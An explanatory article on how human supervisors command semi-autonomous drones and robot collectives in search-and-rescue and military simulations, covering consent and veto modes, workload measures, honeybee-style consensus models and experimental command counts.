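# How human supervisors respond to requests from semi-autonomous units, and which commands they choose, in military and emergency tasks

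## What does a supervisor of semi-autonomous units have to decide?

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task by itself while a person sets its goals, watches its progress and intervenes when something goes wrong. It lies between manual control, where the person steers all the time, and full autonomy, where nobody steers. The machines, called semi-autonomous units, are drones, ground robots, or groups of robots that move and decide together. Military and emergency organisations would like one person to supervise many of them, and researchers have run experiments, mostly in simulators, on how people do this. Sometimes a unit cannot continue until the supervisor answers its request. At other times the unit sends no request, and the supervisor has to judge from a screen whether to intervene.

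Ordinary practice is more cautious. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, US civil rules let one person fly or observe only one small drone at a time unless they have a waiver. In 2019, the US military research agency DARPA also gave at least one operator per vehicle as the baseline for uncrewed military aircraft.

The term dates back to at least 1934, when Roethlisberger and Dickson used it for the division of functions among human workers in a production team, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) applied it to remotely operated submersibles, and the undersea case shows the approach's appeal. When a person steers a robot arm over a slow link, every correction arrives late and the arm overshoots. If the arm corrects itself, the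 delay only slows how quickly the person can assign tasks and learn the results.

### One person, several drones

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) simulates a search for earthquake survivors in which one operator supervises several drones. The map is divided into sub-areas, each with an estimated probability of containing at least one victim. Software assigns the drones to sub-areas, and each drone flies back and forth in strips while a neural network examines its camera images and gives a confidence level to anything that resembles a person.

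The operator has to approve each suspected find because the detection network makes mistakes. Barr and colleagues cite earlier work by Manzini and Murphy, whose detection models matched the best benchmark scores but, in real searches, mistook tree limbs and rocks for people and missed actual victims. How a drone reports a suspected find depends on two confidence thresholds. If confidence is above the higher one, the drone stops, sends an alert and waits. If confidence is between the two, the drone sends an alert that expires and keeps scanning around the object. It dismisses the detection by itself if the closer look does not raise the confidence. The operator also receives malfunction alerts, as well as intelligence messages from outside.

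Without any prompt, the operator can also change the probability for a sub-area, alter a drone's speed, altitude or thresholds, fly a stuck drone by hand, or report a victim that no drone has flagged. Barr and colleagues model the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. The mission is always in some state *s*, which covers the drones' condition, the time elapsed and the results so far. The operator picks an action *a* from the set *A(s)* available in that state, and the mission moves to a new state *s′* with probability *P(s, a, s′)*. Rewards are given for victims found, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Two features of the model matter for what follows: how long an action takes depends on the operator, and the operator can choose to do nothing (the null action), in which case the state still changes. Even a computer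 cannot work out the best policy for such a task in reasonable time, so a person cannot be expected to find it.

### Two meanings of "request"

A *unit request*, such as the drone's alert about a possible survivor, is a message in which a unit asks the supervisor for approval, help or a decision. An *operator command* is an instruction from the supervisor to a unit.

Some of the most detailed experiments in the field call the supervisor's commands "requests", which can confuse readers. *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) put one operator in charge of four simulated robotic collectives, each with 200 drones. A collective is a group of at least 50 robots that sense and communicate locally and decide as a group. The robots in each collective met at a hub to exchange opinions. They had to choose the highest-valued of a finite number of sites, called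 targets, and move the hub there (a best-of-*n* decision). The operator could influence the choice with three instructions, *investigate*, *abandon* and *decide*, and the paper calls all three "requests". A companion paper, *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020), uses both "command" and "request" for the same instructions.

Calling an operator's command a "request" makes some sense, because the system can refuse it. Cody's software ignored an instruction to investigate a target outside a collective's range and showed the operator an error message. *A Model for Mediating Multi-Modal Human Intent into Safe Maneuvers for UAVs* (2026) makes this a design principle, treating an operator's speech or gesture as a request for a manoeuvre, subject to safety constraints. In the human-collective papers, "request frequency" therefore means the rate at which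 people give orders, not the rate at which robots ask for help. The collectives in those experiments report events, such as the discovery of a target, but send no requests that wait for the operator's reply. Evidence on how people respond to such requests has to come from other studies.

### The possible responses

*Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues, 2026) draws on work with Danish and Spanish emergency services. Their operators need to be able to set goals for a whole fleet, to inspect, redirect or take control of a single drone, and to approve or override the software's proposals. Adding the null action gives six responses. The three collective commands map onto these responses, but not one to one.

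| Response | In the drone search | Nearest equivalent with a collective |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Confirm that the object is a survivor | *Decide*, for a target the collective already leans towards |
| Reject | Dismiss the object as a rock | *Abandon* |
| Ask for more information | Open the drone's camera view | No command; the operator clicks on a hub or target to read its details |
| Redirect | Send the drone to another sub-area | *Investigate* |
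| Take over | Fly the drone by hand | Repeated *investigate*, then *decide* |
| Do nothing | Let a low-confidence alert expire | Leave the collective to make its own choice |

The *investigate* command makes uncommitted robots support a target that the operator has named, so it works more like adding votes than asking for more information, despite its name. *Decide* falls between approval and takeover, because the operator ends the selection, but only in favour of a target that already has substantial support among the robots.

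Supervisors can also redirect vehicles as a group. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* describes IMPACT, a US Air Force system in which the operator calls a "play", as a coach would, and software assigns tasks to the vehicles. The operator can change any part of the play while it runs, and the software then reassigns the vehicles.

Doing nothing is the hardest response to interpret because the log shows no command whether the operator is deliberately waiting or has failed to notice a problem. Waiting can be good judgement, since a robot group needs time to settle after one instruction before the next can help. Researchers call allowing this time "neglect benevolence".

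### Consent mode and veto mode

When a supervisor doesn't respond to a proposal, what happens next depends on how the designers have set up the unit. In *consent mode*, the unit waits for the supervisor's approval before it acts, so an unanswered proposal delays the work. In *veto mode*, the unit acts unless the supervisor stops it, so the work continues even if it contains a mistake.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) uses a ten-level scale of automation that covers both consent and veto. The scale runs from level 1, where the human does everything, to level 10, where the machine ignores the human. Consent is level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. "Veto" could describe level 6, where the human has a limited time to object before the machine acts, or level 7, where the machine acts first and then informs the human.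 The paper uses it for level 7. In its simulated reconnaissance mission, four drones classified soldiers as friendly or enemy, and in the veto condition the participant could review a classification and change it afterwards. That is reasonable for a label on a map, but a human can prevent an irreversible action only by objecting before it happens, so it matters which kind of veto a study tested.

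Real designs mix consent and veto. In the earthquake simulation, a high-confidence alert works by consent, since the drone waits for the operator however long that takes. A low-confidence alert is closer to veto, since the drone drops it unless the operator looks or the drone's confidence rises.

A supervisor can also have a formal right to intervene without being able to use it. The National Academies report a NATO working group's conclusion that people have meaningful control only if they are free to choose, can affect the system's behaviour, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and can predict what the system will do. Veto mode can fully meet the first two conditions and still leave a busy supervisor without enough time, understanding or ability to predict the system's behaviour.

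### Workload and situational awareness

*Workload* is the burden that a task puts on the person doing it. Roundtree and colleagues define it as the stress an operator experiences in accomplishing a task over a given period. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. After a trial the operator rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. NASA combines the ratings into a weighted average. To get the weights, the operator goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks the more important of each pair. If *r* stands for a rating and *w* for the number of times the operator picked that item, then

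workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

If someone rates mental demand at 80 and picks it in all five of its pairs, that item adds 5 × 80 / 15, or about 27 points, to their score. Many researchers skip the pairs and average the raw ratings.

The index is a self-report that combines how hard the task was with how well the person thinks it went. Although it is popular, the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in a George Mason University catalogue of questionnaires, gives it only 38% on a checklist of good practice in scale construction. The scores are still usable, but a difference of a few points between two interfaces deserves little weight.

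*Situational awareness* is how well the operator perceives the situation, understands it and predicts what comes next. These are the three levels of a model by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, and experimenters test them with probe questions during the task. Cody and colleagues tested perception by asking which collective was investigating a given target, comprehension by asking which target was the best choice for a given collective, and projection by asking which collective would make the next decision. Each operator answered twelve questions per trial, about one a minute.

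Cody and colleagues also had operators rate their own awareness, scored as perceived understanding minus the amount by which demands on attention exceed the attention available. Probes are better evidence than these ratings, because a supervisor who has not noticed a drone drifting off course cannot know that their awareness is poor, and their rating will not reflect it. But answering probes takes attention away from the units. Roundtree and colleagues made use of this by treating the questions as a secondary task.

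### Why soldiers and rescuers face the same problem

A person supervising a search for earthquake survivors is in much the same position as one supervising a reconnaissance flight. Both have little time and incomplete information that changes quickly. Merritt and colleagues list such information among the conditions of rescue and firefighting, along with hazards that shift during the mission. The National Academies similarly describe military operations as tasks with high consequences and little tolerance for delay or misclassification. Information that has already been collected may also not be usable right away. After the Surfside apartment building collapsed in Florida in 2021, responders had to process the drones' data by hand after each flight.

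Communication links are weak in both military and emergency settings. Cody and colleagues expected this in search and rescue, so they let the operator reach the robots only at the hub, from which an instruction has to spread. DARPA's CODE programme, which *GURU* cites, had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft and included trials with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable. A supervisor working under such conditions has to decide beforehand what the units may do alone. Giving commands can be difficult even with a good link. Voice control is unreliable in noise, and touchscreens draw the operator's attention away at critical moments, according to *A ROS2 based Human-In-The-Loop Framework for UAV Search and Rescue Operations* (2026).

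The two fields differ in the consequences of an error. A false alarm in a rescue wastes a team's time while someone else may be waiting under rubble, whereas a false identification in a military strike can kill the wrong person. Because of that risk, a 2012 US Defense Department directive requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

### What counts as doing well

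Performance in these studies means accuracy, time and, at least in principle, harm avoided. Cody and colleagues measure accuracy as the success rate, the share of decisions in which the collective moves to the highest-valued target in its range. They measure decision time from the start of a decision to the end of the move. Barr and colleagues combine accuracy and time, since their operators try to find as many victims as possible within a fixed time. Workload and awareness help to explain such results, but an operator who feels calm and well informed can still choose badly.

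These scores capture harm least, although it is the outcome that matters most outside the laboratory. Cody's targets had values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0. A collective that chose a 0.9 target when a 1.0 target was available scored a failure, just as if it had chosen a 0.7 target. Roundtree and colleagues partly addressed this by also reporting the average value of the chosen targets. Neither measure accounts for harm such as leaving a survivor behind because an operator dismissed them as a rock when a drone flew over.

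## What do the investigate, abandon and decide commands do?

The three commands each change the opinion, or "state", of some robots at the hub rather than steer a drone. Those robots then influence others, so a command's full effect depends on how the robots choose a target without the operator's input.

### The task

Cody and colleagues placed four hubs 600 m apart, at the corners of a square in a simulated area of about 2 km². Each hub's 200 drones could search up to 500 m away, so the search areas overlapped. Each hub had four targets, sixteen in all, at 150, 250 or 350 m. The operator saw only the hubs at the start, and a target appeared on the screen only after a drone had found it and flown back. The drones judged a target's value with an error of 10%, which made the first estimates fluctuate. In an "easy" first decision the best target was 150 m from the hub, and in a "difficult" one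 it was 350 m away, farther out than worse targets. After each move, a collective began a new search from its new position.

Because the search areas overlapped, two collectives could settle on the same target. The first to move its hub there kept the target and the other returned to its old position, although the experimenters counted a decision for both. Roundtree and colleagues told their operators to prevent two collectives from choosing the same target, so an operator sometimes had a reason to turn a collective away from a good one.

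The simulated drones are better than real ones. They fly at a constant 60 km/h for at least an hour, while many commercial drones can reach that speed but fly for only about 25 minutes. They also send messages directly to one another over 30 m, which is hard for fast-moving aircraft. The published version of the study, *Human-Collective Collaborative Target Selection* (2021), therefore presents disaster response and military engagement as future uses.

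### The honeybee model

The drones choose in roughly the way that honeybees choose a new home. In late spring a colony splits, and about two-thirds of the bees leave with the queen and gather on a nearby branch while scouts look for nest sites. A scout that finds a promising site returns and performs a waggle dance, which tells other bees where the site is. According to *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a kilobot swarm* (2023), a better site gets a longer and livelier dance. According to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a scout that supports one site may also give a "stop signal" to a scout dancing for another, and a bee that receives several becomes uncommitted again. The swarm has decided when enough scouts (a quorum) support the same site.

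Hardly any bees compare sites individually. Most bees in the hive never visit a site, and most of those that do visit only one, according to *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams*. The group as a whole compares the sites, because better sites gain recruits faster.

Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, turned this behaviour into rules for robots. Let Ψᵢ be the share of the group that supports option *i*, and Ψᵤ the share that supports nothing yet. Support for *i* then changes at the rate

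dΨᵢ/d*t* = γᵢΨᵤ − αᵢΨᵢ + ρᵢΨᵢΨᵤ − Σ σⱼΨᵢΨⱼ,

where the sum runs over all the other options *j*. The first term is discovery, as uncommitted members find the option for themselves at rate γᵢ. The second is abandonment, as supporters drop it at rate αᵢ. The third is recruitment, at rate ρᵢ, and the fourth is inhibition by the supporters of rival options, at rate σⱼ. Since the recruitment term contains Ψᵢ itself, support produces more support.

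Inhibition matters most when two options are equally good. Two groups of similar size could otherwise stay deadlocked for a long time. With inhibition, a small chance lead grows, because the larger group sends more stop signals against the other option. *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (2016) identifies this ability to break a deadlock as one of the mechanism's useful properties. Another is that the group's behaviour depends on how good the options are, as well as on which is best. The decision takes longer when all the options are poor, which leaves time for a better one to appear.

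### From uncommitted to executing

Cody and colleagues' original model (M1) applies these four processes to each robot separately. An *uncommitted* robot explores outside the hub. If it discovers a target, it flies back in the *favouring* state; otherwise it gives up and returns uncommitted. In the hub, a favouring robot may recruit an uncommitted one, which then flies out to assess the target before recruiting others. Favouring robots keep going back to reassess their target and sometimes abandon it. A robot that favours another target may also inhibit them in the hub, which sends them out to explore again.

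| Process | Change in the robot | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Uncommitted, then favours *i* | *v*ᵢ × *g*(*d*ᵢ) |
| Recruitment | Uncommitted, then favours *i* | *v*ᵢ*N*ᵢ / *N* |
| Inhibition | Favours *i*, then uncommitted | Sum of *v*ⱼ*N*ⱼ / *N* over all other targets *j* |
| Abandonment | Favours *i*, then uncommitted | α / *v*ᵢ |

Here *v*ᵢ is the target's value, at most 1, and *d*ᵢ is its distance from the hub. *N*ᵢ is the number of robots that favour it, and *N* is the size of the collective, 200. For example, if 40 robots favour a target of value 0.9, the recruitment probability for an uncommitted robot in the hub is 0.9 × 40 / 200 = 0.18. The constant α is the lowest abandonment rate, which applies to a target of value 1. Robots abandon a target of value 0.7 about 1.4 times as fast.

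The function *g*(*d*) = μ*e*^(ξ*d*) / *d* estimates the chance of finding a target at distance *d*. Cody and colleagues set μ = 0.058 and ξ = −0.29 by fitting a curve to 50 simulations of the robots' exploration. (Their printed formula contains *v*ᵢ twice, probably by mistake, since the version in Reina and colleagues has it once.) The constants seem to assume that distance is in hundreds of metres, because in metres the chance of finding a target 150 m away would be practically zero. Reina's simulated robots also worked with targets 1.5 to 3.5 m from home, a hundredth of the distances in Cody's task.

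A robot outside the hub returns with probability 1/τ per unit of time, where τ is the duration of an average round trip for an uncommitted robot, and of a round trip to its own target for a favouring robot. In each unit of time, a robot in the hub is nine times as likely to leave as an uncommitted robot outside is to return. Uncommitted robots therefore spend only about a tenth of their time in the hub, which limits how quickly a command can take effect.

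Under these rules alone, the robots would never stop deliberating, so Cody and colleagues gave each robot a memory of its last 15 messages. A favouring robot detects a quorum and becomes *committed* when it has received 15 messages in a row from robots in the same state that support the same target. It then stays in the hub and commits the undecided or favouring robots that it meets. After a second quorum, among committed robots, it prepares to leave, and after a third it starts *executing*, which means flying to the chosen target. If no messages reach it for 15 message intervals, it leaves anyway. After the robots arrive, one more quorum returns them to the uncommitted state for the next decision. A robot clears its memory whenever it changes state, so messages from one stage cannot count towards the next.

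### Why the original model chooses nearby targets

M1 favours targets close to the hub, although its recruitment formula doesn't include distance, partly because robots are more likely to discover them. With distance in hundreds of metres, *g* is about four times as large at 150 m as at 350 m. A robot is therefore nearly three times as likely to discover a target worth 0.7 at 150 m as one worth 1.0 at 350 m.

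Travel time adds to this advantage. At 60 km/h, a round trip takes 18 seconds to a target 150 m away and 42 seconds to one 350 m away. Supporters of the near target therefore return to the hub, the only place they can recruit or inhibit, more than twice as often. Suppose 40 robots favour the near target by the time 20 favour the far one. The recruitment probability is then 0.7 × 40 / 200 = 0.14 for the near target and 1.0 × 20 / 200 = 0.10 for the far one, so the near target's lead grows even though it is the worse target.

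The honeybee mechanism can also select a better option that is farther away. In one simulation by Reina and colleagues, 500 robots chose an option worth 1.0 at 2.5 m over one worth 0.7 at 1.5 m. When the two options were equally good, the robots favoured the nearer one. Reina and colleagues attribute that bias mainly to the robots discovering the nearer option earlier. Travel time had little effect because the robots returned home with the same probability wherever they had been. In Cody's version, the return depends on the length of the trip, which gives near targets a second advantage. The choice among four targets is also harder than a choice between two.

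M2 corrects only for distance, which is just one source of what Cody calls environmental bias. Cody's doctoral dissertation, *Discrete Consensus Decisions in Human-Collective Teams*, defines this bias as a tendency to favour whatever is easiest to find, evaluate and reach. For instance, a survivor under an intact roof is harder to find than one in the open, so a collective would favour the one in the open even if both were equally far away.

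### How the bias-reducing model corrects for distance

The bias-reducing model (M2) keeps M1's four processes and adds two mechanisms. *Interaction delay* makes supporters of near targets wait in the hub before they start to recruit. Other robots can inhibit them during the wait. After a robot has reassessed its target, the probability that it stops waiting is

*P* = *v*ᵢ / (τₘₐₓ − τᵢ),

where τᵢ is the round-trip time to its own target and τₘₐₓ is the time to a target at the greatest possible distance. The average wait is the inverse of this, (τₘₐₓ − τᵢ) / *v*ᵢ. If the greatest distance is the 500 m limit, τₘₐₓ is 60 seconds. A supporter of a target worth 1.0 at 150 m then travels for 18 seconds and waits for 42 on average, while a supporter of an equally good target at 350 m travels for 42 and waits for 18. Both take a minute. If the near target is worth only 0.7, its supporters wait for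 60 seconds and need 78 in all, so the near target's advantage becomes a disadvantage.

A similar delay follows the first discovery of a target. There the probability of moving on is *v*ᵢ / (1/*g*(*d*ₘₐₓ) − 1/*g*(*d*ᵢ)). Since 1/*g* is roughly the time that a discovery takes, the robot waits for about as long as the collective would have needed to find something at the edge of its range. (The paper states that *g*(*d*ᵢ) is smaller than *g*(*d*ₘₐₓ), but the formula works only the other way round, because *g* falls with distance.)

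*Interaction frequency* makes supporters of distant targets recruit and inhibit more often while they are in the hub. M2 multiplies their rate by *d*ᵢ / *d*ₘᵢₙ, where *d*ₘᵢₙ is the smallest target distance. If that is 150 m, the multiplier for a target at 350 m is 2.33. In the earlier example, with 40 robots for the near target and 20 for the far one, the recruitment probability for the far target rises from 0.10 to 0.23, while the near target stays at 0.14. The far target, which is the better one, therefore gains support faster despite having half as many supporters. According to Roundtree and colleagues, the delay improved the choice of target and the higher frequency made decisions faster.

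The correction assumes that a distant target should get extra help whatever its value. This is reasonable in the simulation, because the task defines the best target by value alone. In a real emergency, distance can itself be a disadvantage. A landing site that is slightly better but twice as far from the casualties may be the wrong choice, and M1's bias would then be of some help.

### What the operator-dependent model removes

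In the operator-dependent model (M3), the robots still search for targets, report them and assess them, but they do not recruit or inhibit one another, so support for a target does not grow by itself. The operator has to build support with *investigate* and then complete the choice with *decide*. At ten robots per *investigate* command, an operator who started with no supporting robots would need six commands to reach the 60 that *decide* requires, and a seventh to decide. The operator needs fewer commands if some robots have found the target themselves.

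Cody and colleagues used M3 as a baseline, to see what people achieve without any judgement from the collective. A collective under M3 waits indefinitely for its operator, whereas one under M1 or M2 eventually makes its own choice. M3 is stricter than the consent mode described in the previous section, because the collective does not propose an action. M1 and M2 resemble veto mode, except that the collective never announces a proposal or a deadline, so the operator has to anticipate the decision from the support figures on the screen.

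### What each command changes

To give a command, the operator picks it from a menu, selects a collective and a target, and presses a button.

| Command | Immediate effect | Invalid when | Can the operator cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigate* | Ten uncommitted robots (5%) switch to favouring the target | The target is outside the collective's search range | No |
| *Abandon* | Robots that favour the target become uncommitted, and the collective ignores it from then on | Fewer than two robots favour the target | Yes |
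| *Decide* | Two robots (1%) commit to the target and then commit others | Less than 30% of the collective supports the target | No |

Roundtree and colleagues say that the operator cannot *abandon* a white target, meaning one without an assigned value. This is the same rule as Cody's minimum of two robots, because a target turns from white to green once two robots have evaluated it.

*Investigate* directs ten robots to support a target, but the target's eventual support varies. Under M1 and M2 the ten can recruit others, so the target may gain many more than ten supporters. It may also gain fewer, since rivals can inhibit the ten, and the robots can abandon the target after assessing it. Under M3 the ten do not recruit others. An operator who wants more support has to repeat the command, but there may not be enough robots available. Commands only reach robots in the hub, so if 150 robots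 are uncommitted and a tenth of them are there, about 15 are available. The first *investigate* uses ten of these, and a second one straight afterwards has to wait until more return. A green circle beside the command on the screen turns red when ten robots have acknowledged it.

*Abandon* makes the robots exclude a target. The operator needs to issue it only once, and it stays active, so the target cannot regain support while the robots consider the others. This makes it the most efficient command when an operator sees a collective drifting towards a poor target nearby. But if the operator abandons a good target by mistake, the collective ignores it until the operator notices. This is presumably why *abandon* is the only command that the operator can cancel, by selecting it in the list of past commands and pressing a button. To counter a mistaken *investigate*, the operator has to strengthen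 support for a rival target or abandon the one that the command helped.

*Decide* ends the deliberation. It first commits two robots, which commit others they meet in the hub, and those robots do the same, so the collective soon leaves for the target. The command is available only when support for a target passes 30%, which prevents an operator from sending 200 robots to a place that few of them have assessed. On the abstract display, which shows each collective as one symbol, a blue outline appears around a target when it passes this threshold, which also shows that *decide* is available.

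Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020) note in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* that the operator can no longer influence a collective's choice after issuing *decide*. Even without that command, the robots start to move on their own once half of the collective supports a target. *Investigate* and *abandon* then have little effect, because *investigate* needs uncommitted robots and *abandon* needs favouring ones, and the committed robots are rapidly converting both. An operator who disagrees with a collective therefore has to act before support reaches 50%.

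### A worked example

Suppose that 40 of a collective's 200 robots (20%) favour a target. The software would reject *decide* at this level of support. The operator issues *investigate* twice, and each command adds ten supporters, which brings the total to 60 (30%) and makes *decide* valid. If the operator then issues *decide*, the collective commits and leaves. Otherwise, it moves by itself if support reaches 100 robots (50%). The operator could reach that level with four more *investigate* commands, but a single *decide* would be quicker.

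The example ignores every other change of opinion. While the operator was giving commands, some robots would discover the target or join it through recruitment, and others would abandon it or switch to uncommitted after inhibition. Recruitment would also become more likely as support grew. If the target is worth 0.9, the recruitment probability under M1 rises from 0.18 with 40 supporters to 0.27 with 60. Under M1 and M2, an operator may therefore need only one *investigate* command to reach the threshold, or none. The example's arithmetic is more accurate under M3, where support does not spread.

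### Different accounts of commitment

The example uses percentage thresholds from Roundtree and colleagues, who write that individual robots commit once 30% of the collective favours a target, and that the collective moves at 50%. Cody and colleagues describe the same system with the rule of 15 messages in a row, which is not equivalent. If only favouring robots send messages, all equally often, and 60 favour target A while 20 favour target B, three-quarters of the messages concern A. The chance that any given 15 messages in a row all concern A is then 0.75¹⁵, or about 1.3%. If nobody favoured B, every message would concern A, and robots could commit to it quickly even with far fewer than 60 supporters. The message rule therefore depends on how supporters are divided between targets, while a percentage threshold depends on what share of the whole collective favours a target.

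Roundtree and colleagues also mention a quorum mechanism that estimates when support has reached 30%, so the percentages are probably a simplified description of the message rule's usual results. Cody and colleagues likewise treat 30% as a sign that a collective is about to commit.

The difference affects how to interpret a *decide* command in the experimental records. If robots begin to commit by themselves at 30%, *decide* becomes available when the collective has nearly made the same choice, so the command can only save time. If commitment depends on a long run of agreeing messages, two targets can compete well beyond that point, and *decide* can determine which one is chosen. The second interpretation is more likely to be right, at least when the robots are split between targets, because the message rule describes how they work in more detail.

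*Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, gives a third account, in which robots begin to commit when 50% favour a target and the collective moves when 50% are committed. It also puts the effect of an *investigate* command at 20 robots, twice the earlier figure. With those numbers, a single *investigate* command would have made *decide* valid in the worked example, and the hundredth supporter would have started the commitment stage instead of the move. For the 2020 experiments, ten is the safer figure, because both papers from that year give it and the software marked an *investigate* command as complete after exactly ten robots had acknowledged it.

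## Which commands do supervisors choose, and when?

Operators used *investigate* far more than the other two commands, seldom used *abandon*, and often let the collective take the final step itself when it could. The evidence comes from two experiments with the same task, one at Vanderbilt University and one at Oregon State University.

### The two experiments

Cody and colleagues recruited 28 people, 15 women and 13 men, from the Vanderbilt campus and the surrounding area. Most were between 18 and 30, and 24 had an undergraduate degree or were studying for one. They used the abstract display. After a five-minute introduction, each person completed three trials of about 20 minutes, one with each model. Before each trial, they trained for five minutes on two collectives, one with an easy decision and one with a hard one. Half began with M1, the original model, and half with M2, the bias-reducing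 model. Everyone finished with M3, the operator-dependent model.

At Oregon State, 33 people used the individual display, which shows every robot. Roundtree and colleagues excluded five of them, four because the software failed and one because the procedure had varied. As a group, the remaining 28 rated themselves better at video games than the Vanderbilt operators did (4.6 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale) and scored slightly higher on a test of mentally rotating objects. They completed one trial with M2, then one with M3, and never used M1.

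Each trial had two parts, one starting with easy decisions (best target near the hub) and one with hard decisions (best target far away). Between the parts, the software moved the hubs back and laid out 16 new targets. A part ended when all four collectives had moved twice, or after six moves if it ran past ten minutes. The researchers analysed each operator's first twelve decisions with each model, giving 336 decisions for each combination of model and display. The difficulty of a collective's second decision depended on where it had just moved, so the numbers of easy and hard decisions differed. With M3, there were 396 easy and 276 hard decisions across the two displays.

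The probe questions came once a minute, starting 50 seconds into each part, and often interrupted operators. Roundtree and colleagues report that with the abstract display, operators were in the middle of an action at 47% of the questions under M2 and 67% under M3. With the individual display, the figures were 13% and 28%. Operators went back and finished the interrupted action at least 98% of the time on average, so the questions probably prevented few commands, though they may have delayed some.

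### Weaknesses of the design

M3 always came last, so the operators already knew the task, the screen and the commands, and Cody and colleagues expected this practice to help them. If operators handled M3 more quickly or with fewer mistakes, practice may be the reason. The Vanderbilt operators also had more practice than the Oregon State operators, having completed two trials before M3 instead of one.

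People were not randomly assigned to displays. The university, the sample and the computer screen also differed between displays, so a difference between displays is weaker evidence than a difference between two models that the same people used.

The significance tests also make the results look more certain than they are. Many of them treat 672 decisions as independent observations, but those decisions came from 56 people, each handling four collectives at once. An operator who likes giving orders will give many in all twelve of their decisions. Differences by a factor of two or more are probably real, but a gap of a tenth of a command between two conditions may be due to chance.

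The participants were mostly students with a few minutes' training, none took part as a professional commander, and a bad choice harmed no one. An experienced incident commander might trust an automatic choice less or be more used to delegating, but these experiments don't show which.

### Commands per decision

Roundtree and colleagues counted the commands that operators issued for each decision. The bottom row adds up their averages.

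| Command | M2, individual display | M2, abstract display | M3, individual display | M3, abstract display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Investigate* | 2.10 | 1.78 | 8.72 | 4.74 |
| *Abandon* | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| *Decide* | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| All three | 2.58 | 2.39 | 9.86 | 5.94 |

*Investigate* accounts for between 74% and 88% of the commands, partly because an operator who wants more support has to repeat it, whereas one *abandon* or one *decide* is enough. The counts are therefore weak evidence of which command people preferred, and are more useful for comparing the same command across models.

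Under M3, nothing happens until the operator issues *decide*, so operators averaged about one *decide* command per decision (0.99 and 1.03). Six *investigate* commands take a target from no supporters to the 60 that *decide* requires. Operators averaged fewer than five *investigate* commands with the abstract display, since some robots find and support the target on their own, but almost nine with the individual display.

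The Oregon State operators who could see every robot issued nearly twice as many commands, which counts against Cody and colleagues' suggestion that people reissue commands when they cannot see what the individual robots are doing. The difference more likely comes from the abstract display's blue outline, which shows the operator when a target has enough support for *decide*. The individual display has no outline, so its users had to read the percentage in a pop-up window or keep adding robots to be safe. These users had also had less practice by then, and the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

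Operators issued more *investigate* commands in hard decisions than in easy ones. With M2 and the abstract display, the average rose from 1.53 to 2.06. Roundtree and colleagues wonder whether operators were steering the collective toward distant targets because it seemed to favor near ones too strongly. But while the number of these commands rose by 35%, decision time rose by 39%, so operators issued them at about the same rate. Cody's figures are consistent with this, as the rate for all commands with M2 was slightly lower in hard decisions (0.60 per minute) than in easy ones (0.70).

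### Leaving a capable collective alone

Operators gave fewer commands when the collective could do some of the work. Under M2, the collective needs no commands, but operators still gave about two and a half per decision. This was 74% fewer than under M3 with the individual display and 60% fewer with the abstract display.

Use of *investigate* fell the most, by 76% with the individual display and 62% with the abstract one, but *decide* also became much rarer. With M2 and the individual display, operators issued *decide* in roughly 38% of decisions and let the collective finish by itself in the rest. With the abstract display, they issued it in about half. They also used it more in easy decisions (0.58) than in hard ones (0.44), which suggests that they often used *decide* to approve a choice that was already going well rather than to force a difficult one.

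Supervisors still checked information often when they held back commands. For each decision under M2, users of the individual display clicked 3.5 times to open or close a target's information window and 1.6 times to open or close a collective's, about twice as many clicks as they made for commands. Under M3, they opened or closed the collective's window less often, 0.9 times per decision. A collective that can act by itself gives its supervisor more to monitor, because its state changes without an order.

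The comparison with M3 makes operators look more restrained than they may have been, since M3 forces them to do nearly everything. M1 is a better comparison, because it also decides by itself but is much less reliable when the best target is far away. Cody and colleagues report how many commands operators issued per minute of each decision, a measure they call request frequency:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
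|---|---|---|---|
| All commands per minute | 0.57 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| *Investigate* | 0.44 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| *Decide* | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| *Abandon* | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Interventions per operator | 4.79 | 2.21 | 5.00 |

These rates are averages for a single collective. An operator with four collectives deciding at once would issue about one command every 23 seconds under M2 and one every 11 seconds under M3. Some decisions under M1 and M2 involved no commands, while the busiest involved more than 2.5 a minute.

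M1 received slightly fewer commands than M2, although it should have received more if operators had matched their effort to the collective's competence. One possible reason is that M1 decides quickly, often before an operator who is busy elsewhere can intervene. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that people who issue many commands may want control because they distrust or misunderstand the collective. This is a guess, because neither experiment measured trust. The similar rates for M1 and M2 could equally reflect a habit of giving a command every so often, whatever the collective is doing.

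### Overriding the collective

Operators intervened to override the collective 4.8 times in twelve decisions with M1 and 2.2 times with M2. Cody and colleagues count an intervention whenever an operator abandons a target that at least 10% of the collective, or 20 robots, already supports. Operators seem to have noticed that M1 was drifting towards poor targets and to have responded by blocking them, without giving more orders overall.

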